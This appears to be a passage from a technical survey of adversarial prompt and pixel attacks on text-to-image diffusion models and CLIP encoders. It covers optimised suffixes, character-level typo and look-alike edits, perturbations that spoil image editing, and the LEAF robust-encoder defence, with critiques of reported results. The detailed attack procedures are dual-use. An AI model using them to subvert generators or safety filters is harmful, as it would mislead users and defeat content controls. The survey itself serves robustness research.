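Most of the suffixes contain words closely related to their target, despite the ban on such words. A suffix containing "terrier", for example, can be expected to produce a picture of a dog. On v1.4, 18 of the 20 suffixes include a type of the target, a brand or another closely related word, counting professions and personal names as references to people. The suffixes for cars include "buick" and "coupe", those for dogs include "chihuahua" and "mutt", and those for knives include "dagger". On v2.1, every suffix for a bird names a tern or a finch.

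The two exceptions on v1.4 both lead to birds. One is "rwby migration reed mone", which turned a car into a bird. When Yang and colleagues added only one of the four tokens to the prompt, the generator still drew a car.

The conclusion that all four tokens are unrelated to birds goes too far. Birds migrate, and some live among reeds, so two of the words are at least loosely related to the target. The single-token test is also weak because the prompt still contains the word "car", and a token could be quite strongly associated with birds yet fail to displace the car. Putting each token in a prompt with no other object, such as "a photo of migration", would better test what the generator associates with it.

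Shahgir and colleagues turned a guitar in a music shop into a piano with the suffix "serendipity upright three bank piano". All five tokens were necessary even though one of them is "piano", so needing the whole suffix doesn't prove that none of its words names the target. Other swaps took fewer words, and adding "chained porsche" was enough to turn a red panda in a forest into a car.

The searches tended to include the target word. When that word was banned, they found synonyms or spelled it with different tokens. Banning single tokens can't easily prevent this, because CLIP's vocabulary has many ways to express the same meaning.

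But even a suffix that names the target doesn't fully explain the result. A person who read "a photo of car" followed by "tern finch" would probably expect a car and some birds, or might be confused, but would have little reason to leave out the car. MMP-Attack removed the original object from 92.0% of images on v1.4 and 95.2% on v2.1, which is a clearer failure of the generator than adding the target object.

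It is less certain how much of this requires an optimised suffix. Stable Diffusion often omits one of two requested objects, as ATM showed with a mountain and a peafowl. Yang and colleagues compared their suffixes with random tokens, but a stricter comparison would add only the word "bird" or "finch" to the prompt. If the car disappeared in half of those images, much of the attack's success would come from the model's known difficulty with drawing two objects.

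The suffixes are also conspicuous to anyone reading the prompt, although Yang and colleagues call them stealthy because word lists may not catch them. "Wild blers rwby migrant" is longer than the prompt it follows, "a photo of person", and the normalised Levenshtein similarity between the original and altered prompts is only about 0.41.

### A similar attack that uses pictures alone

Zhang and colleagues also aim the prompt's vector at pictures, but leave out the caption. They have Stable Diffusion generate ten reference images of the target and minimise

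$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{u=1}^{10}\big(1-\cos(f_u,f_{x'})\big)$$

where f_u is CLIP's vector for reference image u and f_x′ is its vector for the edited prompt. Averaging over ten pictures reduces the influence of features that appear in only one of them, such as a particular background. MMP-Attack's single reference image offers no such protection. To update the tokens, Zhang and colleagues use essentially the same straight-through method.

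They tested the attack on Stable Diffusion v2.1 with 100 full sentences, such as "A carton rests quietly on the kitchen shelf", and ten targets, including a toucan, a pizza and a tractor. For each of the 1,000 combinations, they either added five tokens to the end of the sentence or replaced words other than nouns. They applied the same restrictions to ATM and RIATIG for comparison. The table shows how often a CLIP classifier recognised the target. The last column appears to count a combination as successful if any of its ten images showed the target.

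| Edit | Method | All images | At least one image in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original prompt | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Five tokens added | ATM | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Five tokens added | RIATIG | 0.8% | 2.9% |
| Five tokens added | Zhang and colleagues | 17.9% | 35.1% |
| Words replaced | ATM | 0.5% | 2.2% |
| Words replaced | RIATIG | 1.3% | 4.6% |
| Words replaced | Zhang and colleagues | 25.7% | 44.8% |

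RIATIG did far worse than in its own tests, where it could rewrite most of a sentence. Here it had to keep most of the original prompt and avoid related words. ATM was at a different disadvantage because it was designed to make objects disappear, not to produce a chosen one.

The 17.9% is also far below MMP-Attack's 86.4% on the same version of Stable Diffusion. The prompts are a likelier explanation than the missing caption. "A photo of person" contains only its subject, while a full sentence also describes an action and a place, all of which compete with the new object. Zhang and colleagues also used a different word ban, based on Word2vec, and a different set of targets. The missing caption probably isn't the main reason, since MMP-Attack did about as well with a very small λ as with no caption, and using the best λ instead added only a modest gain compared with the gap between 17.9% and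 86.4%.

Longer suffixes succeeded more often, in 1.6% of images with one token, 14.9% with four and 17.9% with five. Replacing only verbs succeeded in 6.8% of images, compared with 4.0% for adjectives and adverbs and 2.4% for prepositions. Replacing all of them succeeded in 25.7%, nearly twice the sum of the separate rates, so the replacements reinforce each other.

These prompts also contain words related to the target despite the ban. One of the words that produced a cockerel was "pollo", Spanish for chicken, and "deere", as in the manufacturer John Deere, produced a tractor. Zhang and colleagues checked whether CLIP would assign the edited text to the target category. When it did, 66.9% of the prompts produced the target at least once in ten images, compared with 21.8% of all prompts. Success therefore depends heavily on whether CLIP matches the new prompt to the target, even if a person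 wouldn't.

The denoising network matters too. Zhang and colleagues examined the attention map from the first denoising step, which shows how the text relates to each part of the starting noise. They could recognise the final object in this map for 83.6% of successful prompts with one added token. This agrees with Du and colleagues' finding that the outline of the picture forms early.

### Changing the style but keeping the object

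Zhang and colleagues also tried to change the style of a picture, for instance to a sketch or an oil painting, without losing the object. They found the coordinates that represent the object much as QF-Attack finds its steerable key dimensions, except that they replaced the object's name with other names. Their attack adds a penalty for changing those coordinates, whereas QF-Attack tries to change the ones it finds.

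With unaltered prompts, the chosen style appeared in 3.7% of images and the classifier recognised the object in 93.2%. With five added tokens and no penalty, the style appeared in 39.3% and the classifier recognised the object in 71.4%. With the penalty, these figures were 10.5% and 87.8%.

The penalty clearly protects the object, which suggests that the selected coordinates carry information about it. But limiting changes to any large part of the vector would probably protect the object somewhat, because it restricts the attack. A comparison with randomly selected coordinates would show how much the selection contributes.

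### Altering the input picture

When a user edits a photograph with a diffusion model, the model encodes the photograph as a latent, adds noise, and then removes the noise guided by a prompt. In inpainting, it redraws only a selected region. The photograph gives an attacker a second input to manipulate, and pixels are much easier to optimise than words.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *MMAD-Purify*, use this approach. They are a different team from those behind RIATIG and SAGE. Their attack looks for a small change δ to the pixels of picture x:

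$$\max_{\delta}\ \ell\big(h(\tilde{x}(x+\delta)),y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

The function x̃ runs the diffusion model on the altered picture and the prompt. An image classifier h then labels the result, and the loss ℓ is high when this label differs from the correct label y. Each pixel value can change by at most ε, which is 16 on a scale of 255, so a value of 120 can become anything from 104 to 136. The search takes ten steps of projected gradient descent.

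MMAD-Purify is better understood as an attack on image classifiers than as an adversarial prompt attack, because the prompt stays the same throughout. It uses a generator to make its changes harder to remove. If a user asks for a pink sky behind a dog and gets exactly that, the attack still succeeds if the classifier labels the dog a cat.

Running a full diffusion model at every step would be slow, so the attack uses a distilled model, trained to approximate another model's results in at most four denoising steps. A simpler version of the attack took 2.0 seconds on an RTX 3060 graphics card, compared with 6.3 seconds for an earlier method, Diff-PGD. The larger denoising steps reconstruct the picture less accurately, which weakened the attack. MMAD-Purify therefore repeats each noise estimate, averages the results and adjusts them to look more like ordinary random noise.

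Liu and colleagues tested the altered pictures on classifiers protected by purification, a defence that passes each picture through a diffusion model to remove small changes. They used the purification method from the Diff-PGD study and another modelled on their own attack. In the table, the attacker computed every change on the classifier ResNet-50 and then also tried it on five other classifiers. PGD is the ordinary attack, which uses no diffusion model.

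| Defence | Attack | Success on ResNet-50 | Average success on the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diff-PGD's setup | PGD | 35.4% | 43.9% |
| Diff-PGD's setup | Diff-PGD | 79.0% | 50.4% |
| Diff-PGD's setup | MMAD-Purify | 69.5% | 54.9% |
| MMAD-Purify's setup | PGD | 43.5% | 58.5% |
| MMAD-Purify's setup | Diff-PGD | 68.3% | 60.7% |
| MMAD-Purify's setup | MMAD-Purify | 95.5% | 77.1% |

On ResNet-50, each diffusion-based attack did best against the defence that matched it. MMAD-Purify was more successful on the other classifiers, but its lead there was less than five points against Diff-PGD's defence.

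The defence may cause some of the errors. Even ordinary PGD, which doesn't account for purification, did better against the second defence, and the pictures lost more of their original quality under that defence. The comparison doesn't include results for unaltered pictures, which would show how often purification alone leads to a wrong label. Liu and colleagues show examples of inpainting but give no success rates for it, and they leave other inputs, such as depth maps, to future work.

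### Changing pixels to spoil an edit

Other researchers alter pictures to disrupt editing, usually to protect photographs from unwanted changes. *DIA* (2025) describes two earlier approaches. AdvDM misleads the denoising network, while PhotoGuard targets the image encoder so that editing begins from a distorted latent. Both are less effective against editing methods that first run the diffusion process in reverse to find noise that can regenerate the original picture. According to *DIA*, this is because they do not account for how changes pass from one diffusion step to the next. *DIA* instead attacks the reversal itself.

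*Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* (2025) found that altering the picture sometimes made the edited result match the prompt more closely. It attributes this to the model having more freedom to change the original, which may give the prompt more influence. An attack meant to separate the output from the prompt could therefore bring them closer together, and the attacker would have to check the finished edit to find out.

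The changes also become less effective on newer models. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) computed them on Stable Diffusion v1.5 and tested them on Stable Diffusion 3, which uses a transformer instead of the older kind of denoising network. All the methods compared tended to do worse there. MMP-Attack's suffixes also became less effective when transferred between v1.4 and v2.1, but those versions have the same kind of denoising network, so the transfer rates don't show how well the suffixes would work on Stable Diffusion 3.

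## A 2025 query-free attack and its retest of earlier methods

In November 2025, Xia and colleagues published CAHS-Attack (CLIP-Aware Heuristic Search). Like QF-Attack, it has access only to the encoder and looks for the edit that moves the prompt's vector furthest. QF-Attack only adds characters to the end of a prompt, whereas CAHS-Attack first alters three characters inside the prompt and then searches for three more to add at the end. The paper also retests QF-Attack and ATM on prompts for 1,000 kinds of object, compared with the 20 prompts in QF-Attack's original test.

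### From altered letters to a suffix

The first stage is the genetic algorithm without crossover, which keeps the number of altered characters at three. It produces several promising prompts, and each becomes the starting point for a Monte Carlo tree search.

Monte Carlo tree search, best known from programs that play Go, explores a series of choices without trying every combination. Here the starting prompt is the root of the tree. Each branch adds one character, so a path of three branches makes a complete suffix. In each round, the algorithm follows the branches with the lowest average cosine similarity so far until it reaches a prompt that it hasn't extended yet. It adds a new character and runs the text encoder on the result. If the suffix is still too short, it fills the remaining places at random, several times over, and scores each complete suffix. It then updates the average for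 every prompt along the path:

$$V_{\text{new}}=\frac{V_{\text{old}}\,(N-1)+\mathcal{L}}{N}$$

N is the number of visits, including the latest one, and L is the new similarity. If a branch averaged 0.50 over four visits and the fifth gives 0.30, its average falls to 0.46, which makes the search more likely to return to it.

Averaging can make the search pass over a branch that contains one excellent suffix among several poor ones. Suppose three random completions of one branch have similarities of 0.60, 0.58 and 0.25, while those of another are all near 0.45. The first branch averages 0.48, so the search ranks the second higher. CAHS-Attack therefore also records the lowest similarity among all random completions. At the end, it compares the best prompts from the genetic algorithm, the tree and the random completions, and keeps the one with the lowest similarity.

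The tree search saves computation, but an attacker could instead test every three-character suffix. A standard keyboard allows 69³, or 328,509, of them. Running the encoder on them all would take roughly as much computation as generating 470 pictures, which is feasible for a single prompt. Edits inside the prompt are much harder to search exhaustively. For example, "A black bicycle against a brick wall" has 7,140 sets of three character positions, and replacing the characters there gives about 2.2 billion possible prompts.

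### The retest on Stable Diffusion v1.4

Xia and colleagues used the short and long ImageNet prompts from ATM's original tests. They generated 50 images per class, or 50,000 for each method and prompt length.

Besides the CLIP score, they report the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares a whole set of generated images with a set of real ones. An image-recognition network called Inception turns each image into a vector of features. For each set, μ is the average vector and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary together. The distance between the real images (r) and the generated ones (g) is

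$$\text{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

where Tr adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. With only one feature, this is the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the averages are 2 and 5 and the standard deviations are 1 and 3, the FID is 9 + 4 = 13. A higher FID means that the generated images look less like the real ones.

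FID doesn't use the prompts. If every request for a goldfish produced a shark and vice versa, the set of images as a whole, and therefore the FID, would barely change.

Text similarity in the table comes from CLIP, so a low value means a large embedding displacement.

| Prompts | Method | Text similarity | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | No attack | 1.000 | 0.279 | 18.5 |
| Short | QF-Attack, greedy | 0.721 | 0.276 | 23.9 |
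| Short | QF-Attack, genetic | 0.600 | 0.257 | 31.3 |
| Short | PGD | 0.653 | 0.263 | 29.7 |
| Short | ATM | 0.522 | 0.269 | 30.1 |
| Short | CAHS-Attack | 0.185 | 0.149 | 118.9 |
| Long | No attack | 1.000 | 0.318 | 18.0 |
| Long | QF-Attack, greedy | 0.818 | 0.313 | 15.8 |
| Long | QF-Attack, genetic | 0.797 | 0.318 | 16.6 |
| Long | PGD | 0.806 | 0.325 | 15.9 |
| Long | ATM | 0.781 | 0.331 | 16.3 |
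| Long | CAHS-Attack | 0.328 | 0.253 | 79.3 |

On short prompts, CAHS-Attack lowered the CLIP score by 47%, compared with 8% for the genetic version of QF-Attack. On long prompts, it lowered the score by 20%, while the earlier attacks had almost no effect. With those earlier attacks, FID fell slightly, so the attacked images looked a little more like real ones than the unattacked images did.

QF-Attack did much worse in the retest than in its original test, where the genetic version lowered the score from 0.277 to 0.203. Both studies used Stable Diffusion v1.4. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because Zhuang and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.042, which implies a standard error of at most about 0.01 for an average over 20 prompts. Their prompts described simple scenes, which may be easier to disrupt than a bare class name. The search settings may also have differed,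 since Xia and colleagues don't report the ones they used for QF-Attack. On short prompts, the genetic algorithm did best in both studies, followed by PGD and then greedy search.

### Most of the damage comes from inside the prompt

Xia and colleagues also tested the two stages separately, and replaced the searched suffix with a fixed one, "###".

| Edit | CLIP score, short | CLIP score, long | FID, short | FID, long |
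|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.279 | 0.318 | 18.5 | 18.0 |
| Searched suffix only | 0.259 | 0.323 | 26.7 | 16.0 |
| Three characters inside the prompt only | 0.163 | 0.256 | 65.6 | 29.9 |
| Inside the prompt, plus "###" | 0.160 | 0.257 | 110.8 | 74.4 |
| Inside the prompt, plus searched suffix | 0.149 | 0.253 | 118.9 | 79.3 |

The three characters inside the prompt account for 89% of the full attack's effect on the CLIP score for short prompts and 95% for long ones. The tree search alone did about as well as genetic QF-Attack, which scored 0.257 and 0.318. CAHS-Attack's large lead therefore comes mainly from where it makes its edits rather than from a better suffix search.

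The position matters because an edit inside the word "bicycle" removes that word's vector, which a suffix can't even change.

In an independent test, *Robustness in Both Domains* made up to four single-character edits anywhere in captions from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, using access only to the text encoder. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, three edits lowered the average CLIP score from 0.315 to 0.195. This 0.120 drop is close to the 0.116 drop that CAHS-Attack's genetic stage achieved on short prompts, although the captions and search methods differed.

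Searching for a suffix improved the CLIP score by only 0.011 on short prompts and 0.004 on long ones compared with using "###". Xia and colleagues nevertheless present this comparison as evidence that the search is necessary.

The FIDs are harder to explain. Adding "###" to prompts that already had three altered characters raised the FID by about 45 for both prompt lengths but hardly changed the CLIP score. A searched suffix without the other edits had little effect on the FID for short prompts and slightly lowered it for long ones. The paper doesn't discuss the jump caused by "###". Perhaps three hash marks push the picture away from a photographic style once the subject's name is broken. The tests may also have used different numbers of images, and FID tends to be higher for smaller samples.

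Swapping the methods, so that the tree search edits the prompt and the genetic algorithm chooses the suffix, gave CLIP scores of 0.181 for short prompts and 0.285 for long ones. The swapped version did worse than the original but still much better than any earlier attack. It also did worse than using the genetic algorithm inside the prompt with no suffix, so the genetic algorithm seems to be the better search for edits inside the prompt.

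### Does the altered prompt still ask for the same thing?

CAHS-Attack and QF-Attack change about the same number of characters. For "A photo of a bicycle", CAHS-Attack's three substitutions and three added characters give a normalised Levenshtein similarity of 0.74, while QF-Attack's added space and five characters give 0.77. But QF-Attack leaves every word of the original prompt intact, whereas CAHS-Attack may corrupt the name of the subject. It probably does so most of the time on short prompts, because they contain almost no other specific content.

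A person can still read "bic)cle" as "bicycle", but some ImageNet classes have much shorter names, such as "hen", which three substitutions could remove completely. A generator that then drew something other than a hen wouldn't have made a mistake. Xia and colleagues don't report how often the edits changed the class name or whether people could still read it.

An edit can also turn one word into another. When *Robustness in Both Domains* allowed any two single-character edits, "bear" became "beer", "stop sign" became "shop sign" and "bananas" became "bandanas". The generator drew what the new captions described, so these weren't failures. The study therefore banned edits that introduced new English words, although "grads" was still allowed because it wasn't in the dictionary. CAHS-Attack's published method includes no such rule, so its results may include some images that correctly show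 what an altered prompt described.

CAHS-Attack therefore largely tests whether Stable Diffusion can recognise a damaged word, while QF-Attack tests whether it can ignore gibberish after an intact request. The retest suggests that Stable Diffusion v1.4 is much worse at recognising damaged words.

### Why long prompts are harder to attack

A long prompt often describes its subject in several ways. If it mentions orange scales, fins and a glass bowl, the generator may still draw a goldfish after an attack has disrupted the effect of the word "goldfish". Five extra characters also make up a smaller part of a long prompt.

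The token limit can cut off a suffix, so it could also protect some long prompts. It can't be the main explanation, since the suffix attacks lowered the average text similarity on long prompts to about 0.8. If the encoder had received none of the suffixes, the similarity would have stayed at 1.

*Robustness in Both Domains* found a similar pattern when it compared MS-COCO with Flickr30k, whose captions tend to be longer. The first ten captions average about 10 words in MS-COCO and 15 in Flickr30k. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, two edits lowered the CLIP score by 0.085 for MS-COCO and 0.056 for Flickr30k.

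Part of the difference may come from the measurement. The CLIP score depends almost entirely on the subject when the prompt is short, but with a long prompt, the bowl, the water and the lighting can still raise the score when the goldfish is missing. CAHS-Attack could therefore have removed the subject from many images despite its score of 0.253 on long prompts. An object detector would show how many, but the retest didn't use one.

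The results on long prompts also show that how far an attack moves a prompt's embedding doesn't reliably predict its effect on the picture. Genetic QF-Attack moved the long prompts' vectors by 0.203 on average without changing the CLIP score. On short prompts, ATM moved the vectors further than genetic QF-Attack did but lowered the score by less than half as much. ATM mostly adds real words, which can change the meaning of the text without removing the original object from the picture.

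### ATM's high success rate and low impact

The ATM paper reported success rates of 91.1% on short prompts and 81.2% on long ones. In the retest, the attack lowered the average CLIP score by only 0.010 on short prompts and raised it by 0.013 on long ones.

The two measures can disagree even about the same picture. ATM counts an attack as successful if CLIP matches the picture better to any other class than to the requested one. Suppose a picture scores 0.280 for "silver salmon" and 0.270 for the next-best class. If an attack changes these scores to 0.270 and 0.275, it counts as a success, although the salmon score fell by only 0.010. Changes like this are easy to produce when classes are similar, such as the more than a hundred dog breeds in ImageNet.

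That probably isn't the whole explanation, because many of ATM's published examples show the object disappearing completely. Pictures of the wrong object score about 0.200. If each picture were either intact or completely wrong, a drop from 0.279 to 0.269 would mean only about 13% were wrong. Prompt selection may account for some of the gap. ATM's success rate may count a class as a success if just one of its 100 candidate prompts works, whereas the retest averages over 50 images per class. Xia and colleagues don't say which candidates they used.

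They also don't make clear whether the CLIP score compares the pictures with the original prompts or the altered ones. Using the altered prompts would favour CAHS-Attack, because a garbled prompt matches almost any picture badly, while ATM's readable additions might match its pictures well. They more likely used the original prompts, since the attack's stated aim is to make the picture differ from the original request. CAHS-Attack's high FIDs, which don't depend on this choice, show that its pictures changed a great deal.

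### Evidence from newer image generators

Xia and colleagues describe their attack as transferable, but they tested it only on Stable Diffusion v1.4, released in 2022. According to *oboro* (2025), a paper on training an image generator with limited data, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 typically combine CLIP with T5, a language model that is better at interpreting spatial relationships. Other generators use the language model Gemma.

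There is little evidence on whether encoder-based attacks can still change the content of these generators' images. There seems to be no published test of such an attack on Stable Diffusion 3.5 or FLUX, and the closest studies each differ in an important way.

The most direct evidence comes from SDXL, which uses two CLIP text encoders. *Robustness in Both Domains* attacked both at once by maximising the average displacement of their embeddings. Four edits lowered SDXL's CLIP score from 0.319 to 0.191, and Stable Diffusion v1.5's from 0.315 to 0.174. The average similarity between the original and altered vectors fell to 0.26 on SDXL and 0.13 on v1.5. A second encoder seems to make the attack slightly harder but doesn't stop it. Because both encoders are of the same type, the result is little evidence about T5.

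*MetaLogic* (2025) tests FLUX and DALL·E 3 with 800 pairs of prompts that are worded differently but logically equivalent. This measures whether the generators respond consistently to rewording, not whether they withstand edits chosen to move the text vectors. *Tuning Just Enough* (2026) does attack generators with several text encoders, but its attacker first tampers with the model itself, which someone who can only edit prompts couldn't do. Replacing the "o" in "dog" with an identical-looking Cyrillic letter then makes the model generate a different object, such as a cat or a banana. *Erased, But Not Forgotten* (2025) is mainly about restoring concepts that developers have removed from a model, but it also reports that prompt attacks that work on Stable Diffusion often fail on FLUX, which it attributes partly to T5.

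SAGE succeeds against DeepFloyd, which uses only T5 to encode text, so T5 doesn't make a generator immune to all adversarial prompts. However, SAGE needs gradients through the whole generator.

T5's design could both hinder and help an encoder-based attack. An attacker would have to find one edit that disrupts both T5 and CLIP, which split text into tokens differently. T5 also has no summary vector like CLIP's, so the attacker would have to combine its token vectors into a single measure of displacement. But each position in T5's encoder takes in the whole text, including later words, so a suffix can change even the vector for "bicycle".

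## Typing errors and text encoders trained to tolerate them

Most of CAHS-Attack's effect comes from corrupting letters inside words, which people also do by accident. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) limited the attacker to three kinds of error that a person might make. The table shows their examples for "A red ball on green grass under a blue sky".

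| Kind of error | Altered words |
|---|---|
| Typing | "rde" for "red", "skky" for "sky" |
| Look-alike | "rêd" for "red", "0n" for "on" |
| Sound-alike | "read" for "red", "SKY" for "sky" |

The attacker can introduce typing errors by deleting, inserting, replacing, swapping or repeating characters, or by adding a space. The attacker can also change a letter's case, but this has no effect on Stable Diffusion.

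### Comparing sets of pictures

A single picture depends partly on the random seed, so Gao and colleagues compare the whole range of pictures that each prompt can produce:

$$\max_{c'}\ \mathcal{D}\big(p_\theta(x|c')\,\|\,p_\theta(x|c)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(c,c')\le\epsilon$$

Here c is the original prompt, c′ is the misspelt one, and p_θ(x|c) is the probability of generating picture x from prompt c. D measures the distance between the two prompts' picture distributions, and d measures the distance between the prompts themselves. The distributions can't be written down explicitly, so the attack estimates D from a batch of pictures for each prompt.

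Gao and colleagues tried four versions of D, and two worked best. One is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. An image encoder turns every picture into a vector of length 1, and with the cosine similarity they use, the squared MMD is the squared distance between the average vectors of the original and new batches. If every original vector is (1, 0) and the new vectors are split evenly between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the new average is (0.5, 0.5) and the squared MMD is 0.5. If all the new vectors are (0, 1), the squared MMD is 2.

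The other is a t-test on CLIP scores, all measured against the original prompt. In its simplest form, the statistic is

$$t=\frac{\bar{s}-\bar{s}'}{\sqrt{(v+v')/N}}$$

where s̄ and s̄′ are the average scores before and after the edit, v and v′ are the variances, and N is the number of pictures in each batch. If the average falls from 0.28 to 0.25 across 15 pictures and both standard deviations are 0.03, t is 2.7. With standard deviations of 0.06, it is only 1.4. The search therefore favours errors that spoil most of the pictures over errors that ruin a few.

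A version of D that included the misspelt prompt's own text vector did poorly. The search could probably raise that version's value by moving the vector without changing the pictures.

The attack first deletes each word in turn and ranks the words by how much the pictures change. It then tries five random errors in the most important word, keeps the most damaging one and moves on to the next word. It stops when D passes a threshold or the search reaches its step limit.

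Gao and colleagues report averages of 12 to 21 queries per prompt, but they count a whole batch of pictures as one query. If the search uses 15 pictures per batch, as their evaluation does, it generates about 185 to 320 pictures per prompt. They also suggest subtracting the queries used to rank the words, although those pictures take just as long to generate. The experiments took about three days per 100 prompts on an A100, or 43 minutes per prompt.

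### How much damage the errors did

The main test used Stable Diffusion and four sets of 100 prompts, from ChatGPT, users of image generators and two collections of captions. The unaltered prompts had an average CLIP score of 0.273. This table averages the results over the four sets.

| Measure guiding the search | Kind of error | Character edits | Drop in CLIP score | Success according to people |
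|---|---|---|---|---|
| t-test | Typing | 2.6 | 0.055 | 81% |
| t-test | Look-alike | 2.1 | 0.058 | 82% |
| t-test | Sound-alike | 5.3 | 0.058 | 82% |
| MMD | Typing | 1.8 | 0.039 | 80% |
| MMD | Look-alike | 1.3 | 0.036 | 81% |
| MMD | Sound-alike | 3.9 | 0.021 | 77% |

The two searches stopped at different thresholds, so the table doesn't show which measure is better. CAHS-Attack's three edits inside short prompts lowered the score about twice as much as the typing errors found with the t-test. That attack can use any characters and tests many more candidates.

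For the last column, three people rated how well the pictures matched the original prompt. An attack counted as a success if the rating fell by more than one point. Gao and colleagues left out prompts whose rating rose by more than one point, which inflates the success rate. For example, if 72 of 100 ratings fell by more than one point and 10 rose by more than one point, they would report 72 out of 90, or 80%. They also write that the human score is never below 75%, but their results include scores as low as 70%.

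Human ratings hardly varied, although the drop in CLIP score varied almost threefold. With ChatGPT's prompts and MMD, sound-alike errors lowered the score by only 0.015 but succeeded 80% of the time. The CLIP score may not have reflected damage that people saw, or the raters may have marked images down for ordinary variation between seeds. Having people rate two batches of images from the same unaltered prompt would help to distinguish these explanations.

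People make errors of this kind, but the search picks unusually harmful ones. *ProTIP* (2024) distinguishes such worst-case errors from random ones, and proposes a way to estimate, with statistical guarantees, how robust a generator is to random errors. When Gao and colleagues misspelt important words by hand, without a search, many of the pictures still came out right. They present this as evidence that their search is useful, but it also suggests that ordinary typing errors are often harmless. However, *Curriculum-DPO++* (2026), a paper on training image generators to match preferences, includes examples of misspelt prompts that its models still get wrong.

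### Is the encoder the only target?

Gao and colleagues argue that their attack misleads the diffusion process as well as the text encoder. They compared a search that only pushes the text vectors apart with one that degrades the images while keeping the text vectors similar. For typing errors in ChatGPT's prompts, each one-point drop in text similarity came with a drop in the images' CLIP score of 0.21 points under the first search and 0.46 points under the second.

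That doesn't show that the denoising network is at fault, because a prompt edit can affect it only through the text encoder. The second search also selects for this combination of similar text vectors and worse pictures. A simpler explanation is that CLIP's summary vector, which they used to measure text similarity, misses some changes in the full sequence that Stable Diffusion receives.

### Choosing look-alike characters by their pixels

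In *Character As Pixels*, Kou, Pei and colleagues (2023) focus on look-alike characters. They cite an earlier case in which replacing the second "B" in "Big Ben in the rain" with a Cyrillic letter produced mushrooms instead of a clock tower. Their attack, Char-Grad, targets one word, such as "brown" in a prompt about brown dogs, and is meant to change only what that word describes.

Char-Grad measures how different two characters look by comparing the sets of pixels, P, that they cover:

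$$D(c_1,c_2)=1-\frac{|P(c_1)\cap P(c_2)|}{|P(c_1)\cup P(c_2)|}$$

If two letters share 60 pixels and together cover 80, the difference is 0.25. The attack looks for the smallest total difference that still changes the picture as intended. (The reported averages of 71 and 79 can't be on this scale, since each altered character adds at most 1. They may be pixel counts.)

Char-Grad judges a candidate by dividing the picture's CLIP similarity to the rest of the prompt by its similarity to the target word. This ratio must rise, for example from 0.25/0.20 = 1.25 to 0.24/0.16 = 1.5. Because even a tiny rise would pass this test, Char-Grad requires a higher ratio in later rounds.

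On 1,000 captions from each of two collections, Char-Grad altered 17% and 12% of the target word's characters and made about 220 and 243 queries to Stable Diffusion. LeapAttack, a method adapted from attacks on text classifiers, altered 25% and 23% and needed more than 550 queries. But the final score uses the same CLIP ratio that guides the search, so the comparison is partly biased towards Char-Grad, which optimises that ratio.

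### When a typing error makes another word

One of Kou and colleagues' examples replaces the "n" in "man" with "p", which makes "map", so a generator that draws a map has followed the prompt. Replacing "red" with "read" raises the same problem. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues ask whether one should expect the picture to stay the same when an attack changes a prompt's keywords.

Replacing whole words is riskier still. When Gao and colleagues tried two word-replacement methods from research on text classifiers, a white cat became "a green cat" or "a white guy", and a wooden chair became "a wooden camera". Such changes often don't affect how a classifier rates the mood of a film review, but they do change what an image generator should draw. Gao and colleagues therefore used only character edits.

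Chanakya, Harsha and Singh (2024) studied an older type of generator in *Robustness of Generative Adversarial CLIPs Against Single-Character Adversarial Attacks in Text-to-Image Generation*. They introduced the rule that a changed word can't be another English word, so "bicycle" can become "bicycke" but "wall" can't become "ball". A program enforces the rule by looking up any changed words in a dictionary.

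*Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) adopts the rule, but its published algorithm differs slightly, accepting an edit only if it reduces the number of English words. The algorithm rejects changing "wall" to "ball", which leaves the number unchanged, but it also rejects any edit to a name that isn't in the dictionary. And it could accept an edit that joins two words into one new word, such as deleting the space in "a board" to make "aboard".

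Neither version guarantees that a person can still read the prompt. Some earlier studies of text classifiers used rules closer to real typing, such as allowing only characters from neighbouring keys, or leaving short words and each word's first and last letters unchanged. Abad Rocamora and colleagues' attacks produce prompts such as "8hree teddy bears" and "!rizzly bear", which are readable but which a person is unlikely to type by accident.

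### Teaching the encoder to ignore misspellings

A spelling corrector might seem the obvious defence. According to Abad Rocamora and colleagues, however, earlier work on text classifiers showed that an attacker can easily get past one. Their own defence, LEAF (Levenshtein Efficient Adversarial Finetuning), retrains CLIP's text encoder so that a misspelt caption gets nearly the same vector as the original caption had before retraining:

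$$\min_\theta\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{S'_i:\ d_{\text{Lev}}(S_i,S'_i)\le k}\ \big\|f_{\text{CLIP}}(S_i)-f_\theta(S'_i)\big\|^2$$

S_i is a caption, and S′_i is a version within k character edits that also obeys the rule about new words. f_CLIP is the fixed original encoder, and f_θ is the copy being retrained. The inner part finds the most damaging misspelling, and the outer part adjusts the copy to reduce the damage. If the original encoder maps the caption to (3, 4) and the copy maps the worst misspelling to (1, 1), the loss is 4 + 9 = 13. Training might move the misspelling's vector to (2, 3), which lowers the loss to 2.

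This objective is nearly the opposite of QF-Attack's, which is to find the text that moves the vector furthest. Because the new encoder is trained to match the original encoder's vectors, it can replace the original in Stable Diffusion without retraining the denoising network.

### A quick attack for training

Training requires finding a damaging misspelling for every caption in every batch. A caption of 60 characters has 121 places for a one-character edit (60 characters to replace and 61 gaps to fill). With 69 possible characters at each place, there are more than 8,000 versions of the caption.

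LEAF tests only 100 edits. It first tries a space at each of 50 random places and keeps the place where the space moves the encoder's output vector furthest. It then tries 50 random characters there and keeps the one that moves the vector furthest. For example, if a space in the middle of "bicycle" moves the vector further than one inside "against", the attack tries letters and symbols at that place in "bicycle". It can miss a place where a space is harmless but another character would do damage.

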